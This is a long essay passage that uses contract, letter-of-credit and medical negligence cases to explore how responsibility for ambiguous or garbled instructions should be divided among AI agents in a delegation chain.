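A drawing also does not count as a design specification just because it is called a design. A key factor, according to the Federal Circuit in *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025), is how much discretion the contractor has. The contractor in that case planned to collect a site's stormwater in a single feature such as a pond, as an early drawing appeared to show. Maryland's rules called for many small features instead, and the contractor asked for $1.8 million more. The court refused the claim because the drawing was only approximate and the contract left the contractor to design a system that met local rules. It also upheld an order for the contractor to repay $418,406 that the Army had already paid towards the change.

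That is a useful test for hand-offs between AI agents, because an instruction usually contains both a method and a goal. The test has to be applied to the particular detail that went wrong, as the court did with the slab and the generators. The invented brief for Dana's flight sets a refundable fare and a latest landing time, but leaves the airline and the airport open. The agent that wrote the brief should answer for a wrong landing time, and the delegate should answer for picking an airport with no train early enough to reach it.

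### Whose reading of an unclear contract counts

A specification can be sound on one reading and useless on another. Courts choose between readings by asking what the words would mean to a reasonable reader in the parties' position, not what each side privately had in mind. Lawyers call this the objective test. According to *Ambiguities*, an archived page from a manual for Department of Justice lawyers, a term is ambiguous only if more than one meaning is reasonably consistent with the contract's language, so disagreement alone is not enough.

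If both readings pass that test, American courts often choose the one less favourable to the party that wrote the words, so the other party does not need to prove that its reading was better. This rule, called *contra proferentem* ("against the one who puts it forward"), encourages careful drafting and protects people who have to accept or reject a document as it stands.

The Court of Claims' *Wpc Enterprises, Incorporated v. the United States* (1964) applied the rule to a contract for Air Force generators. The drawings linked five components to particular manufacturers, and the government said the parts had to be made by those firms or with their permission. The contractor thought it could use identical parts from other manufacturers. The contract said that some other components "shall be" a certain firm's, whereas the drawings for these five used softer phrases such as "may be purchased".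 The government replied that an exact part number meant exactly that part, and that it had no time to test substitutes. Judge Davis found the arguments closely balanced and decided for the contractor because the government had written the contract.

The court held the government responsible for the drawings even though Beech Aircraft had written them for its own manufacturing and purchasing. The government had reused them without adapting them properly. An orchestrator that pastes someone else's text into a brief is in much the same position, because it chose to send that text to a delegate that had no part in writing it.

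The two sides had discussed the five components before the government awarded the contract. Each learned the other's view but left believing, without good reason, that the other had given way. Davis called the talks "one prolonged minuet of cross-purposes". Both sides were at fault, but the loss fell on the government because it had written the ambiguous wording and had not made its position clear when the contractor objected. Stating an interpretation may therefore not clear up an ambiguity unless the other side understands that the matter is closed.

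### Weatherstripping in Maine

A bidder who spots a mistake in the documents could exploit *contra proferentem* by saying nothing, pricing the job on the cheaper reading and demanding extra money later. To prevent this, courts require a bidder on a government contract to ask about a patent (obvious) ambiguity before bidding. A bidder who stays silent loses the benefit of *contra proferentem*.

The Court of Claims' *Beacon Constr. Co. of Massachusetts v. The United States* (1963) shows how this works. The company had agreed to build 275 homes and 7 laundry units in Presque Isle, Maine, for the Public Housing Administration. The dispute was about weatherstrips, which seal the gaps around doors and windows. The specification began, "Weatherstrips for entrance doors shall be brass, bronze, zinc or stainless steel strips", but later in the same sentence it required a tight seal "on all 4 edges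 of doors and casement and double hung sash" (a sash is a window). On one drawing, a large red arrow ran from a note about metal weatherstrips to an ordinary window.

Beacon read the clause as covering only doors, because its opening words mentioned doors. The homes were also getting storm windows, a second layer outside the ordinary ones, and Beacon understood that builders did not normally weatherstrip a window behind a storm window, even in Maine. The government's inspectors visited regularly and never mentioned missing weatherstripping. They objected only after the work was complete and tenants complained of draughts.

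The government relied on the rest of the clause and the drawing. Its standard text covered windows, and the architect testified that the word "windows" had been left out of the clause's opening by accident. A former employee of the agency, who by then worked for Beacon, testified that the agency had decided against weatherstripping the windows and had forgotten to correct the rest of the clause. The government said the inspectors had expected the strips to be installed at the very end.

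The court thought there was "something to be said for both sides" and did not choose between them. It decided the claim under another clause, which required the contractor to submit any discrepancy in the drawings or specifications to the official in charge of the contract. A contractor who resolved one alone did so "at his own risk and expense". The invitation to bid also let bidders request an interpretation in writing, and every answer was to be added to the specifications. Beacon's president had noticed the problem immediately but had not asked about it. The government had paid another firm $16,144.81 to fit the strips and withheld that sum from Beacon. The court let the government keep it.

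A month or so before Beacon signed, its window subcontractors asked the architects who drafted the specification about the ambiguity. This did not help Beacon, because it showed that people on its side knew about the problem, and an informal conversation was not the written request the agency had invited.

Another dispute on the same housing project was much simpler. The contract required three nails at many of the joints between rafters and girders, and Beacon used two. Rafters in many bedrooms separated from their supports. Beacon said three nails would not fit everywhere, but officials found that it had also left out the third nail in many places where it would have fit. Beacon lost most of this claim too, recovering only $1,487.75 for an extra roof tie that the government had agreed to pay for.

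### How obvious an ambiguity has to be

Beacon's case was easy because its president admitted noticing the problem. Usually no one admits this, so the court has to decide what a competent bidder would have noticed. Davis said in the generator case that a contractor need not ask about every possible doubt unless the contract clearly warns it to. In *Beacon*, the Court of Claims said a bidder had to ask only about an obvious omission, inconsistency or discrepancy of some importance.

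Judges disagree about where that line falls. In the *Balfour Beatty* dispute, the drawing implied an 18-inch slab, but the government's consultants had calculated that it needed to be 24 inches. A board of contract judges thought this conflict should have led the contractor to ask. The Federal Circuit disagreed, and noted that the final slab was almost twice as thick as the calculations required. If the contractor had asked which figure was right, it might well have been told 24 inches, which was also wrong.

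An omission in the specifications can be as obvious as a contradiction. In a case that the U.S. Postal Service's contract appeals board decided in 2020, the specifications required a contractor to buy a camera system through a "pass through" pricing process, but the documents never described it. The contractor did not ask about the process and could not recover the $85,547 it had paid for the system.

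Sometimes an ambiguity makes no difference to the loss. The Texas dredging contract covered material that had built up since the channel was "last dredged", which could mean the last full dredging in 1978 or some emergency work in 1981. The company said it had relied on the later date. The trial court thought the ambiguity was patent, but the Federal Circuit did not need to decide whether it was. Experts had testified that material left for four years was no harder to remove than material left for one, so the misunderstanding had not caused the difficulty the company complained of. Investigators of a failed hand-off should likewise check whether an ambiguity contributed to the failure before arguing over the wording.

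### Two ships called Peerless

Occasionally neither reading prevails. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 case in the English Court of Exchequer, a seller agreed to supply 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, but the buyers refused it, saying they had meant the October one.

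The court held that this was a good defence if the facts were as the buyers said. Lawyers usually take the case to mean that there is no contract when the parties attach different meanings to an essential term and neither has reason to know what the other means. The seller keeps the cotton and the buyers keep their money. Neither has broken a promise, and the misunderstanding can arise even if both were careful.

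Courts rarely go this far. In the generator case, the Court of Claims noted that the parties to an ambiguous contract have usually failed to agree on the disputed point, and that this seldom invalidates the whole contract. A contract is also hard to undo after someone has done the work. If an AI agent books a room at the wrong Hotel Central, the parties can cancel and start again, but once Dana has slept there, someone has to pay for the room.

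### Why a contractor has less protection than an agent

The sugar rule protects agents who honestly misread an order, but a contractor, like a seller, must deliver what the contract requires. *Contra proferentem* may protect a contractor who misread the contract, but only if the other side wrote the ambiguous wording and the ambiguity was not obvious.

This difference exists because an agent has a duty to put the principal's interests first. The principal takes the profit or loss on the purchase, and the agent receives a fee or commission. A contractor may look after its own interests within the terms of the deal. It can choose the cheapest method that meets the specification and add a margin to its price for bad soil or a difficult channel. It keeps the savings if the work costs less than it estimated, so it cannot expect the owner to pay whenever the work costs more.

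The timing of questions also differs. A contractor should ask about a patent ambiguity before committing to a price, because the answer may change the bid, while an agent's duty to ask can last until it acts. In *Beacon*, the Court of Claims did not decide whether the discrepancy clause would have affected the builder's rights if the problem had first appeared after the builder signed.

AI delegates fit neither model well. An orchestrator's sub-agent can't protect itself against a risky goal by charging more, and it usually can't refuse the job. A travel company that sells a service through an AI can do both, so it is reasonable to hold the company to a promised result. Its customers may also think the AI is acting for them and expect it to mention a better option that earns the company less. Whether the company owes them that depends on what it undertook to do, which can't be settled just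 by the friendly manner of its website's assistant.

### One taxi, ordered in two ways

Suppose Dana has reached Lisbon on Thursday and needs to get from her hotel to the 9 a.m. meeting on Friday. Her assistant sends a transport AI this instruction:

> Book a taxi from the hotel to the client's office for 08:15 on Friday 12 March.

The drive normally takes 25 minutes, but roadworks announced a week earlier have doubled that. The taxi comes on time, and Dana arrives at 09:05. The assistant chose the departure time and the transport AI followed it, so the fault is in the instruction, much as it was with Spearin's sewer. The message also gave no deadline, so even a delegate that knew about the roadworks had no particular reason to think 08:15 was too late.

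Now suppose the assistant had written this:

> Get the traveller from the hotel to the client's office by 08:50 on Friday 12 March, for no more than €30.

The transport AI books the same taxi, and Dana is again five minutes late. This time the transport AI chose the departure time, and it could have looked up the roadworks. The assistant gave it the deadline and the freedom to decide how to meet it, so the fault lies in the execution.

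Many real instructions combine a detailed order with a statement of its purpose: "Book a taxi for 08:15 so that she arrives by 08:50." A court following *Spearin* would probably still hold the assistant responsible for the time it specified, since a general statement of purpose does not usually cancel a detailed order. But the delegate now knows enough to discover that the order will fail. If it checks the route, sees a fifty-minute drive and books the taxi without mentioning the problem, it is at fault too. It should report the problem before continuing, as Spearin and the hospital's builder did.

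A delegate given a goal is not at fault for every failure to meet it. If a water main bursts at 08:20 and closes the road, a taxi firm that had guaranteed arrival by 08:50 might owe Dana a refund, because it sold a result and could have charged for the risk. A transport AI that had booked a sensible taxi with time to spare would have done nothing wrong. If the assistant also insists that Dana cannot leave before 08:15, the delegate has almost no choice in how to meet the goal. Because of the roadworks, no taxi can meet both requirements, and a competent delegate would say so instead of booking one.

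## A vanilla purchase through a chain of banks: an instruction changed by a telegraph code

Beacon and the government argued over a specification that both had in front of them. In a longer chain, the party that writes an instruction and the party that carries it out may never see the same words. This happened in the 1920s to Dawson Partners, which was buying vanilla from a seller in Batavia, now Jakarta. Dawson wanted a certificate of quality from "experts" before anyone paid. The instruction went out by cable in a code that used the same word for "expert" and "experts". The bank in Batavia paid on a certificate from a single expert, and the seller had fraudulently shipped mostly rubbish.

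Dawson was paying by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who hands over certain documents. Bartholomew (1959) describes the steps in *Relations between Banker and Seller under Irrevocable Letters of Credit*. The buyer asks its bank to issue the letter and promises to repay whatever the bank pays under it, plus a commission. The bank notifies the seller directly or through a bank in the seller's country. The seller then presents the documents, such as the carrier's receipt for the cargo, and the bank pays if they match the letter.

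Banks check the documents, not the goods, so a buyer may have to repay its bank for worthless goods if the documents are in order. The certificate was therefore Dawson's main protection against a dishonest seller. Dawson refused to repay the Equitable Trust Company of New York, the bank that had issued the credit, and the bank sued.

### The instruction at each hop

The credit required a Dutch government certificate, issued by "experts who are sworn brokers" and signed by the Chamber of Commerce. According to *Equitable Trust Company of New York v. Dawson Partners, Ltd* (1927), in Lloyd's Law Reports, the instructions went through a correspondent, a bank that does business for another bank where that bank has no office. Dawson had nominated this correspondent, and Equitable had adopted it.

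| Bank | Who chose it | What it had to work from | Readings open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable | Dawson | "experts" | More than one expert |
| Correspondent | Dawson nominated it and Equitable adopted it | Dawson's terms, before coding | More than one expert |
| Bank in Batavia | Reached through the correspondent | A code word for "expert" or "experts" | One expert, or more than one |

Dawson's English wording, "experts who are sworn brokers", was clearly plural. It marks the plural three times, in "experts", "are" and "brokers", so a slip in one word would probably not have hidden it. Telegraph codes saved money by removing such repetition. The instruction became ambiguous when somebody put it into a code that could not mark the plural.

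The bank in Batavia could honestly read the code word as singular, but it may have had a chance to notice the ambiguity. If its codebook gave both meanings, anyone who looked up the word would have seen them. The bank could have cabled back to ask, or told the seller from the start to provide two experts, which would have satisfied either reading. Once it had told him that one was enough, adding a second would have been much harder.

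### Three courts

Mr Justice Bateson tried the case in 1926 and found for Equitable. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision the same year, and in 1927 the House of Lords also found for Dawson. The courts also had to consider what "Chamber of Commerce" meant, but the route the instruction took seems to have mattered to the result.

Lloyd's Law Reports, in its summary of the trial, describes the instructions as going "through channel selected by defendants", meaning Dawson. Its summary of the appeal refers instead to a correspondent "nominated by defendants and adopted by issuing bank".

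If the correspondent was working for Dawson, the coded cable was in effect Dawson's own instruction. The cable could fairly be read as requiring one expert, and under the rule from the sugar case Dawson would have to accept that reading. If the correspondent was working for Equitable, Dawson's only instruction was the one Equitable received, which required more than one expert. Equitable was then asking Dawson to repay money that Dawson had never authorised anyone to spend.

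Lord Justice Scrutton, one of the three appeal judges, apparently had little sympathy for Dawson. In *The nature and importance of the bank's security*, Chrystie (1973) quotes him complaining that businessmen could not use letters of credit if they raised objections "which are at the best technical". This suggests that he dissented and that Lords Justices Bankes and Atkin formed the majority.

The House of Lords took a stricter view. Viscount Sumner held that a bank can claim repayment only if it strictly observes the conditions about documents. Harfield, in *Identity Crises in Letter of Credit Law*, treats Sumner's words, "no room for documents which are almost the same", as the classic statement of the rule. Banks still rely on Sumner's judgment, as Indian Overseas Bank did in the 2009 English case *Fortis Bank S.A./N.V. & Anor v Indian Overseas Bank*.

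### Is one expert nearly as good as two?

Scrutton had a point about technical objections. In *Rayner v Hambro's Bank*, a 1942 case Chrystie discusses, the credit required documents covering "Coromandel groundnuts", but the carrier's receipt described "machine-shelled groundnut kernels". Everyone in the trade knew the two were the same. The Court of Appeal still held that the bank was right to refuse the documents, because nobody could expect a bank to know the terms used in thousands of trades.

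Chrystie thinks parts of that judgment went too far, because a bank should be able to make reasonable enquiries about what its instructions mean. He also points out that strictness can hurt the buyer it is supposed to protect, since a bank that rejects documents over a trivial difference may deprive the buyer of goods needed for another contract.

The objection about the vanilla was more substantial. A seller can bribe or fool one expert more easily than two. Harfield gives the example of a buyer who asks for a certificate from George Washington Successors and gets one from Ananias Associates, named after a biblical liar. The buyer chose the first firm so that nobody would have to judge whether another was good enough, and a bank clerk has no way of judging that.

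Dawson did not have to prove that a second expert would have exposed the fraud, because the bank had paid outside its authority, and the same rule applies to other such payments. If Dawson had sued the bank for damages for carelessness, the likely effect of a second inspection would have mattered much more.

### Why the last bank's good faith was not enough

The rule from the sugar case protects a delegate against the party that gave it the unclear instruction. The bank in Batavia may have been protected against whoever sent the coded cable, but the rule gave no protection against Dawson, which had asked for "experts" in plain English.

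When the last bank in the chain acts in good faith, the dispute therefore moves back up the chain. If the correspondent had ordered the payment in Batavia, it might have had to bear the cost and then try to recover it from Equitable. Recovery would depend on who had chosen the code and whether Equitable had agreed to its use. The loss should in principle fall on the party responsible for making a clear instruction unclear, but it may stop before it gets there because a party along the way has gone bankrupt or has a contract that excuses it.

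An intermediary is also responsible to its delegator for the instruction it received and to its delegate for the instruction it passed on. Chrystie argues that once a bank has notified a seller of the terms of a credit, it can hardly add qualifications later. An honest vanilla seller who had been promised payment on one expert's certificate would have had a strong claim to the money, even though the buyer had never agreed to those terms and the bank between them had promised the buyer something different.

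An orchestrator that turns a request about a novel into one about a song is in the same position, since it still has to answer to the user.

### Whose agent was each bank?

An agent that hires a helper is usually responsible to the principal for the helper's mistakes. This changes if the helper is really the principal's own agent, so responsibility in a chain depends on whom each intermediary was working for.

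In an ordinary international transfer, the payer's bank acts for the payer, and the payee's bank acts for the payee when it receives the money, as AustLII explains. It is harder to say whom the banks in the middle act for. AustLII's *International payments gone wrong* describes a ruling that a correspondent bank received money as the agent of its own customer, rather than of someone further along the chain.

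Responsibility for the correspondent bank was hard to assign because both Dawson and Equitable helped choose it. Equitable could argue that it only used the bank its customer asked for, but a customer who suggests a bank does not necessarily take charge of the messages sent through it. Equitable's job was to get the terms of its credit to Batavia, and it could have insisted on a plain-language cable or asked for a copy of the decoded text. Dawson would have had to supervise three banks to do the same. The Lords' result seems right on these facts, though it would be less convincing if Dawson had insisted on that correspondent and code after Equitable warned it of the danger.

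### Who bears the risk of the channel?

A message can also change without any delegate misreading it. In *Harvey & Co. v. Keiser* (1936), a New York sugar dealer telegraphed his broker in Newfoundland to offer 2,000 bags at "one forty". The telegraph company delivered the price as "one cent". The broker found a buyer for 12,500 bags and wired the order back without repeating the price. The dealer accepted the order, but refused to deliver when he discovered the mistake.

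Cotillo ordered the dealer to pay $3,875. That is 31 cents a bag, and the market price was $1.31, which suggests that Cotillo took the garbled price to be one dollar. The dealer had written the correct price, but the broker was his agent, so the mistake was like that of a clerk who forwards the wrong instructions. Cotillo added that when one of two innocent people must suffer, it should be the one whose conduct misled the other.

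That principle doesn't quite explain the result, because the dealer's only misleading conduct was to send an accurate telegram through a company that garbled it. The stronger point against him was that the error occurred between him and his own broker. Another American decision, *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Cowin & Co.*, treated the telegraph company as an independent contractor rather than the sender's agent. Cotillo thought this might have raised a debatable question if the dealer had telegraphed the buyer directly.

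The English case of *Henkel v Pape* (1870) involved a direct message and had the opposite outcome. A buyer who had earlier enquired about fifty rifles telegraphed an order for three. The telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three", and the seller shipped fifty. The court held the buyer to only three, because the clerk had authority to send the message only as the buyer wrote it.

The two results are compatible if a sender bears the risk of errors in messages to its own agent, but not necessarily in messages to the other party. That would also explain why the courts in Dawson's case cared whose correspondent it was. But the rule ignores whether a party could easily have caught the mistake. The sugar dealer received an order for more than six times the quantity he had offered, which might have made him wonder what price the buyer had seen.

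### What the banks' own code says now

Most letters of credit today incorporate rules published by the International Chamber of Commerce. The current version, UCP 600, came into force in 2007. Under Article 37, a bank that uses another bank to carry out the buyer's instructions does so at the buyer's expense and risk. The first bank is not responsible if the second fails to carry out the instructions passed to it, even if the first bank chose the second. Article 35 excuses banks from responsibility for many errors in transmission, and for errors in translating or interpreting technical terms.

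Equitable would have a better case under these rules. It could argue that Dawson had accepted the risk of mistakes by the correspondent and in the cable. Dawson could reply that even if the rules excuse a bank for another bank's mistake, a certificate from one expert still does not meet an instruction that required more than one. UCP 600 still requires documents to match the credit, and an issuing bank normally examines them itself before it charges its customer. Equitable had the original instruction and could see that the certificate came from one expert. Dawson's reply seems stronger if Equitable had that chance to refuse the certificate, but "at the buyer's risk" is broad enough to make the outcome uncertain.

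The commercial case for article 37 is that banks charge modest fees for handling credits and would charge more if they had to insure against every foreign correspondent's mistakes. But the rule puts the risk on the buyer, who is least able to reduce it because he or she seldom sees the messages between banks and usually has no contract with the correspondent. A travel company could write a similar clause about the AI agents its assistant uses, and a customer like Dana would have just as little control over them.

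Article 9 gives the buyer a little protection. A bank that notifies a seller of a credit indicates that its notice accurately reflects the terms it received. The bank must therefore check its notice, but only against the message it received. If the plural was already missing from that message, an accurate notice would repeat the fault.

### Comparing the words

To find where Dawson's instruction changed, an investigator has to compare the text each party received with the text it sent on. Dawson's request has the plural "experts", which is missing from the version the bank in Batavia acted on. An investigator who had only the last message would see a bank that asked for one expert's certificate and got it.

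The comparison has to be between the plain wording before coding and the plain wording after decoding. The code word that arrived in Batavia could be identical to the one sent, so comparing the two cables would show no change. With the sugar telegram, the company had altered the text itself, so comparing the two copies would have exposed the error.

For the same reason, the bank in Batavia would not have exposed the error by repeating the code word back. The sender would have recognised its own word and seen nothing wrong. The bank needed to say in ordinary language that it would pay on a certificate from one expert, and that message had to reach somebody who still had Dawson's original request.

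## A misread prescription: dividing a loss between writer and reader

The vanilla dispute could only end with Dawson either repaying the bank or not. But when two careless parties injure a third person, a court can hold both liable and divide the cost. Some of the clearest examples come from medicine, where one professional writes a short instruction and another carries it out.

*Prendergast v Sam and Dee Ltd* reached the English Court of Appeal in 1989. Dr Stuart Miller had prescribed three items for Prendergast, an asthmatic patient with a chest infection. Two were for the asthma, and the third was 21 tablets of the antibiotic Amoxil. Mullan (1989) explains in *Importance of legible prescriptions* that the pharmacist, Peter Kozary, supplied the asthma drugs correctly but dispensed Daonil instead of Amoxil. Daonil lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes. Prendergast was not diabetic,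 and the tablets left him with permanent brain damage.

Miller's handwriting was bad enough that "Amoxil" could pass for "Daonil". But the prescription and the way Prendergast presented it offered at least five clues to the right drug:

- The strength was normal for Amoxil but wrong for Daonil.
- The patient was to take the tablets three times a day, and people usually took Daonil once a day.
- The tablets would last only seven days, which was unlikely for a diabetes drug.
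- The other two items were well-known asthma treatments, and doctors rarely put asthma and diabetes drugs on one prescription.
- Diabetes drugs were free under the National Health Service, but Prendergast did not claim free treatment.

Kozary's reading was therefore reasonable for the word alone but not for the whole prescription. Another letter in the same issue said that a computer would not let through 250 mg of Daonil three times a day.

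Mr Justice Auld, the trial judge, found both men negligent. He held that a doctor must write legibly enough to allow for mistakes by a busy pharmacist who might be distracted. He assigned 75% of the responsibility to Kozary and 25% to Miller. According to *Illegible prescriptions* (Magrath, 1988), this was apparently the first such case in which the patient successfully sued the doctor as well as the pharmacist.

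Pharmacists already had a duty to check with the doctor if they were unsure of the handwriting, as the health minister Kenneth Clarke told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). But that duty does little for the patient if the pharmacist misreads a word and feels no doubt.

### Why the pharmacist's mistake did not excuse the doctor

Miller appealed. His lawyer accepted that someone could reasonably misread the word on its own, but argued that the clues should have made Kozary telephone the surgery, and that Kozary's failure to do so broke the chain of causation. A later event breaks the chain when it is so independent or unexpected that courts no longer treat the earlier wrong as a cause of the harm.

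Lord Justice Dillon rejected the argument for two reasons. Miller had been careless himself, so he could not use Kozary's carelessness as a defence. And despite all those clues, it was foreseeable that a pharmacist would supply Daonil.

The first reason doesn't quite answer Miller's argument that his own carelessness had stopped mattering. The second is much stronger. Doctors have to write clearly because pharmacists sometimes overlook things, so a pharmacist's oversight can hardly cancel that duty. Similarly, an orchestrator that presents a guess as a fact should expect some delegates to miss the evidence against the guess.

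### A legible prescription for the wrong strength

In *Horton v Evans & Anor* (2006), a High Court case decided by Mr Justice Keith, the prescription was read correctly but was for tablets eight times the patient's usual strength. Cathy Horton, an American lawyer working in London, had for years taken one 0.5 mg tablet of the steroid dexamethasone a day. In July 2001 she asked Dr Timothy Evans for another month's supply. He prescribed 28 tablets of 4 mg and did not write how many she should take or how often.

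The pharmacist, N'Guessan Gabla, could see seven earlier prescriptions on his screen, all for 0.5 mg tablets. He noticed the increase, but was satisfied when he looked up the drug in the standard reference book and found a usual range of 0.5 to 10 mg a day. Tablets of 4 mg were not available in Britain, so he supplied 55 tablets of 2 mg, all he had, labelled "Take as directed by your doctor". Horton did not read the label and took one a day as usual.

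Keith thought checking the range might have been enough for a new customer. But Gabla knew Horton's history, so he also had to consider whether Evans had meant to write 4 mg at all. The pharmacy chain's own manual told staff to query any change of strength with the patient or the doctor. The expert witnesses agreed that Gabla should have queried this one, and the prescription was not urgent. Keith found him negligent.

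The missing dose was a more obvious defect, but asking about it would probably have achieved nothing. Evans or Horton would have answered "one a day", and Gabla would have dispensed the same tablets, since 4 mg a day was within the range. He needed to ask whether Evans meant to increase the strength eightfold. An agent can therefore ask a sensible question and still miss the mistake.

Unlike banks, pharmacists must check even a clear instruction before carrying it out. NPS's *Common law duties of prescribers*, an Australian guide, describes the pharmacist's responsibility as independent of the doctor's and as a safeguard against obvious errors. How far a delegate should question a clear instruction depends on whether checking it is part of the delegate's job.

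### The doctor who trusted the label

Horton became ill from a later repeat prescription, not from the tablets Gabla supplied. At the end of July she visited Dr Russell Elwell in New York State to ask for a repeat. He saw from the label that the bottle had held 55 tablets of 2 mg, and Horton had probably told him that this was four weeks' supply. He concluded that she was taking 4 mg a day and prescribed 4 mg tablets. His arithmetic was correct, but he repeated Evans's mistake.

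Horton took one of these tablets a day from August. In late October her health broke down, and she went into a psychiatric hospital with paranoia and anxiety attacks. The medical experts agreed that she would probably have come to no harm if she had gone back to 0.5 mg at the end of July.

The pharmacy company argued that Elwell had been negligent and had broken the chain of causation. Keith rejected both points. A doctor repeating a long-standing prescription for a well-informed patient can usually rely on the doctor who chose the treatment, and the company had brought no expert evidence to the contrary. Elwell's prescription also depended on Gabla's mistake, since he had relied on a label that existed only because Gabla had dispensed the tablets without asking. Gabla accepted that other doctors might rely on his labels.

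The company was therefore liable for the harm. Evans had already settled with both Horton and the company, so Keith did not have to divide responsibility between doctor and pharmacist. Horton later received £1.43 million, according to World Insurance Report's *Liability, awards and settlements*.

In a chain of AI agents, the equivalent of Gabla is an agent that has the context to catch a mistake but passes it on. The next agent may then assume the instruction has already been checked, and may have no good reason to check it again.

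### By mouth or by injection

In *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company* (1962), the Louisiana Court of Appeal decided a case about an underspecified instruction. Dr John Stotler was treating a three-month-old girl, Robyn Norton, with the heart drug Lanoxin. Her mother gave it to her by mouth every day, even in hospital. On 2 January 1960 Stotler told the mother to increase that day's dose, then wrote on the hospital's order sheet, "Give 3.0 cc lanoxin today for 1 dose only".

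Stotler did not mention that the mother was giving the drug or that the child should swallow it. Lanoxin came as an elixir for swallowing and in a form for injection that was five times as strong. Three cubic centimetres of the elixir contained 0.15 mg of the drug, and the same volume for injection contained 0.75 mg. His first order, two weeks earlier, had named the elixir and given the dose in milligrams as well as by volume. Repeating either detail would probably have prevented the misreading.

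The senior nurse on duty had done mostly administrative work for some years and was helping out on a busy ward. She knew Lanoxin only as an injection, so she didn't realize that the order failed to specify which form to give. A nurse who knew both forms would have noticed.

She thought the dose was large and asked two doctors about it, but not Stotler. One thought she was asking about the quantity of a drug the child was taking by mouth, and answered that Stotler must have meant what he wrote. The other thought she meant an injection of one cubic centimetre, and testified that he had advised her to ask the doctor who wrote the order. She injected all three cubic centimetres, and the child died about an hour and a quarter later.

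Judge Landry, writing for the court, found the nurse negligent because she gave a drug she did not know well without calling the doctor who had ordered it. Since she asked other doctors instead, she had to make sure they understood her. Her questions were well meant but left out the most important detail, which was that she meant to inject the drug. The first doctor testified that he would have warned her if he had suspected this. A restatement of the task should therefore include what the delegate is about to do, even if that seems obvious.

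Stotler was negligent too. His insurer argued that no one could have foreseen such a gross mistake by a nurse, but Landry disagreed, because the order fitted both forms of the drug. At least two of the nurses who testified took cubic centimetres to mean an injection. Landry also stressed that Stotler knew far more about the drug than the nurse he was instructing, so he was responsible for making his meaning unmistakable.

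### How a court sets the shares

The Louisiana court held the nurse and the two insurers each liable for the whole award, without assigning percentages, so the parents could collect all of it from any one of them. British courts often do the same. A wrongdoer who has paid can then claim a contribution from the others, so the injured person doesn't have to wait while the wrongdoers argue about their shares.

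In England, each wrongdoer's contribution must be "just and equitable" given its responsibility for the damage. Fenwick Elliott's *Legal Briefing* (2011) quotes Lord Justice Denning, who explained that a court must consider both the "causative potency" of each factor and its blameworthiness. Causative potency is how strongly an act contributed to the harm, and blameworthiness is how badly the party behaved.

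Either legible handwriting or a careful reading would have prevented the injury, so on cause alone the Shapley calculation would assign Miller and Kozary half the loss each. The 75% against Kozary presumably reflects how many clues he missed.

The court's idea of cause also differs from a simple test of what would have happened otherwise. In *Reclaiming motion by CAR against Muftah Salem Eljamel and NHS Tayside* (2022), a Scottish appeal, a hospital had failed to arrange an urgent scan for a woman with a damaged disc in her back, which would have led to an operation within days. Instead, a surgeon operated on her privately about ten weeks later and negligently injured her. Without the hospital's delay, that operation would not have happened.

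The hospital's operator, NHS Tayside, accepted that the delay was causally connected to the injury. The court still held the surgeon responsible for all of the £2.8 million in damages. Lord Turnbull explained that the woman's condition had not worsened while she waited, and the delay had not made her more vulnerable to bad surgery. A rule that assigns fault to the earliest decisive error might well have assigned it to the missed scan.

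In *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International*, the English Court of Appeal held that a judge dividing a loss may also consider faults that did not cause it. Building Law Monthly's *Assessment of Contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* notes the court's provisional view that such faults should carry less weight and be closely connected with the damage. If Keith had needed to divide the loss, Gabla's failure to ask about the missing dose might have counted slightly against the pharmacy, even though asking would have changed nothing.

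None of this gives an exact answer. In *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), Lord Reed called the exercise "somewhat rough and ready" and accepted that different judges could reasonably reach different figures. A 13-year-old girl had stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car that was going too fast. On the same facts, the trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on her, the first appeal court 70%, and the UK Supreme Court 50%. If an automated judge gave one agent 63% of the blame for a failed run, that figure would imply more precision than courts claim.

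### When the last reader should pay more

There are good reasons to put the larger share of the loss on the last party that could have noticed the danger. That party can often prevent the harm with one telephone call, and after it acts there may be nobody left to catch the mistake. It may also have facts that the writer lacked or forgot. Gabla had Horton's earlier prescriptions on his screen, whereas Evans apparently wrote 4 mg without checking.

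But courts have no fixed rule that the last party pays more. In *Lovecchio v Rosenthal*, an American case described in *Physician and Pharmacist Liability*, a cardiologist prescribed three times the typical dose of a heart drug and the pharmacist supplied it as written. The patient had a stroke after the first dose and later died of its complications. The jury awarded $1 million, with $750,000 to come from the doctor and $250,000 from the pharmacist, the reverse of the split in *Prendergast*.

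The difference makes sense because Miller had chosen the right drug and Kozary supplied another one, whereas the cardiologist chose a dangerous dose and the pharmacist failed to catch it. Failing to catch someone else's mistake usually seems less serious than making it. Turnbull's opinion mentions a similar result in *Widdowson's Executrix v Liberty Insurance Ltd*, where two health boards each had to pay only 15% after negligently missing chances to save a man injured in a road accident.

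Automatically putting the larger share on an AI agent would be especially unfair when the agent sees only a fragment of the task. Suppose an orchestrator divides Prendergast's prescription among three dispensing agents. The agent that receives the antibiotic can't see the asthma drugs and doesn't know whether the patient claimed free treatment. But it can see the strength, the three daily doses and the seven-day supply. If it supplies Daonil anyway, it deserves much of Kozary's share.

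If the orchestrator is the one that misreads the word, and it sends only "Supply 21 Daonil tablets", the dispensing agent loses nearly all the clues to the mistake. The orchestrator should then bear the larger share of the loss, even though the dispensing agent acted last, because the orchestrator had the full prescription and removed the evidence of its own mistake.

The dispensing agent might still be partly at fault if its job includes checking that a drug suits the patient. It can see that the dose and diagnosis are missing, and it cannot do the check without them, so it should ask for them or refuse to supply the drug. An agent that only packs boxes has no such duty.

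The kind of knowledge the delegate lacks also matters. The nurse in *Norton* could not rely on her ignorance of the oral form, because a nurse working on a children's ward should have known about it. Elwell did have an excuse for not knowing Horton's true dose, because the label and the patient both misled him. A language model usually knows in what forms a common drug is sold, so AI agents will seldom be able to claim the nurse's kind of ignorance. But they depend on other agents for the facts of the case, so they will often have Elwell's excuse.

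A rule that always put most of the loss on the last party would also create a bad incentive. AI agents don't pay damages, but the companies that run them may. Under such a rule, companies earlier in the chain would have less reason to pass on facts that could prevent a loss.

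## A trading program and a mistaken price: whose understanding counts when software acts

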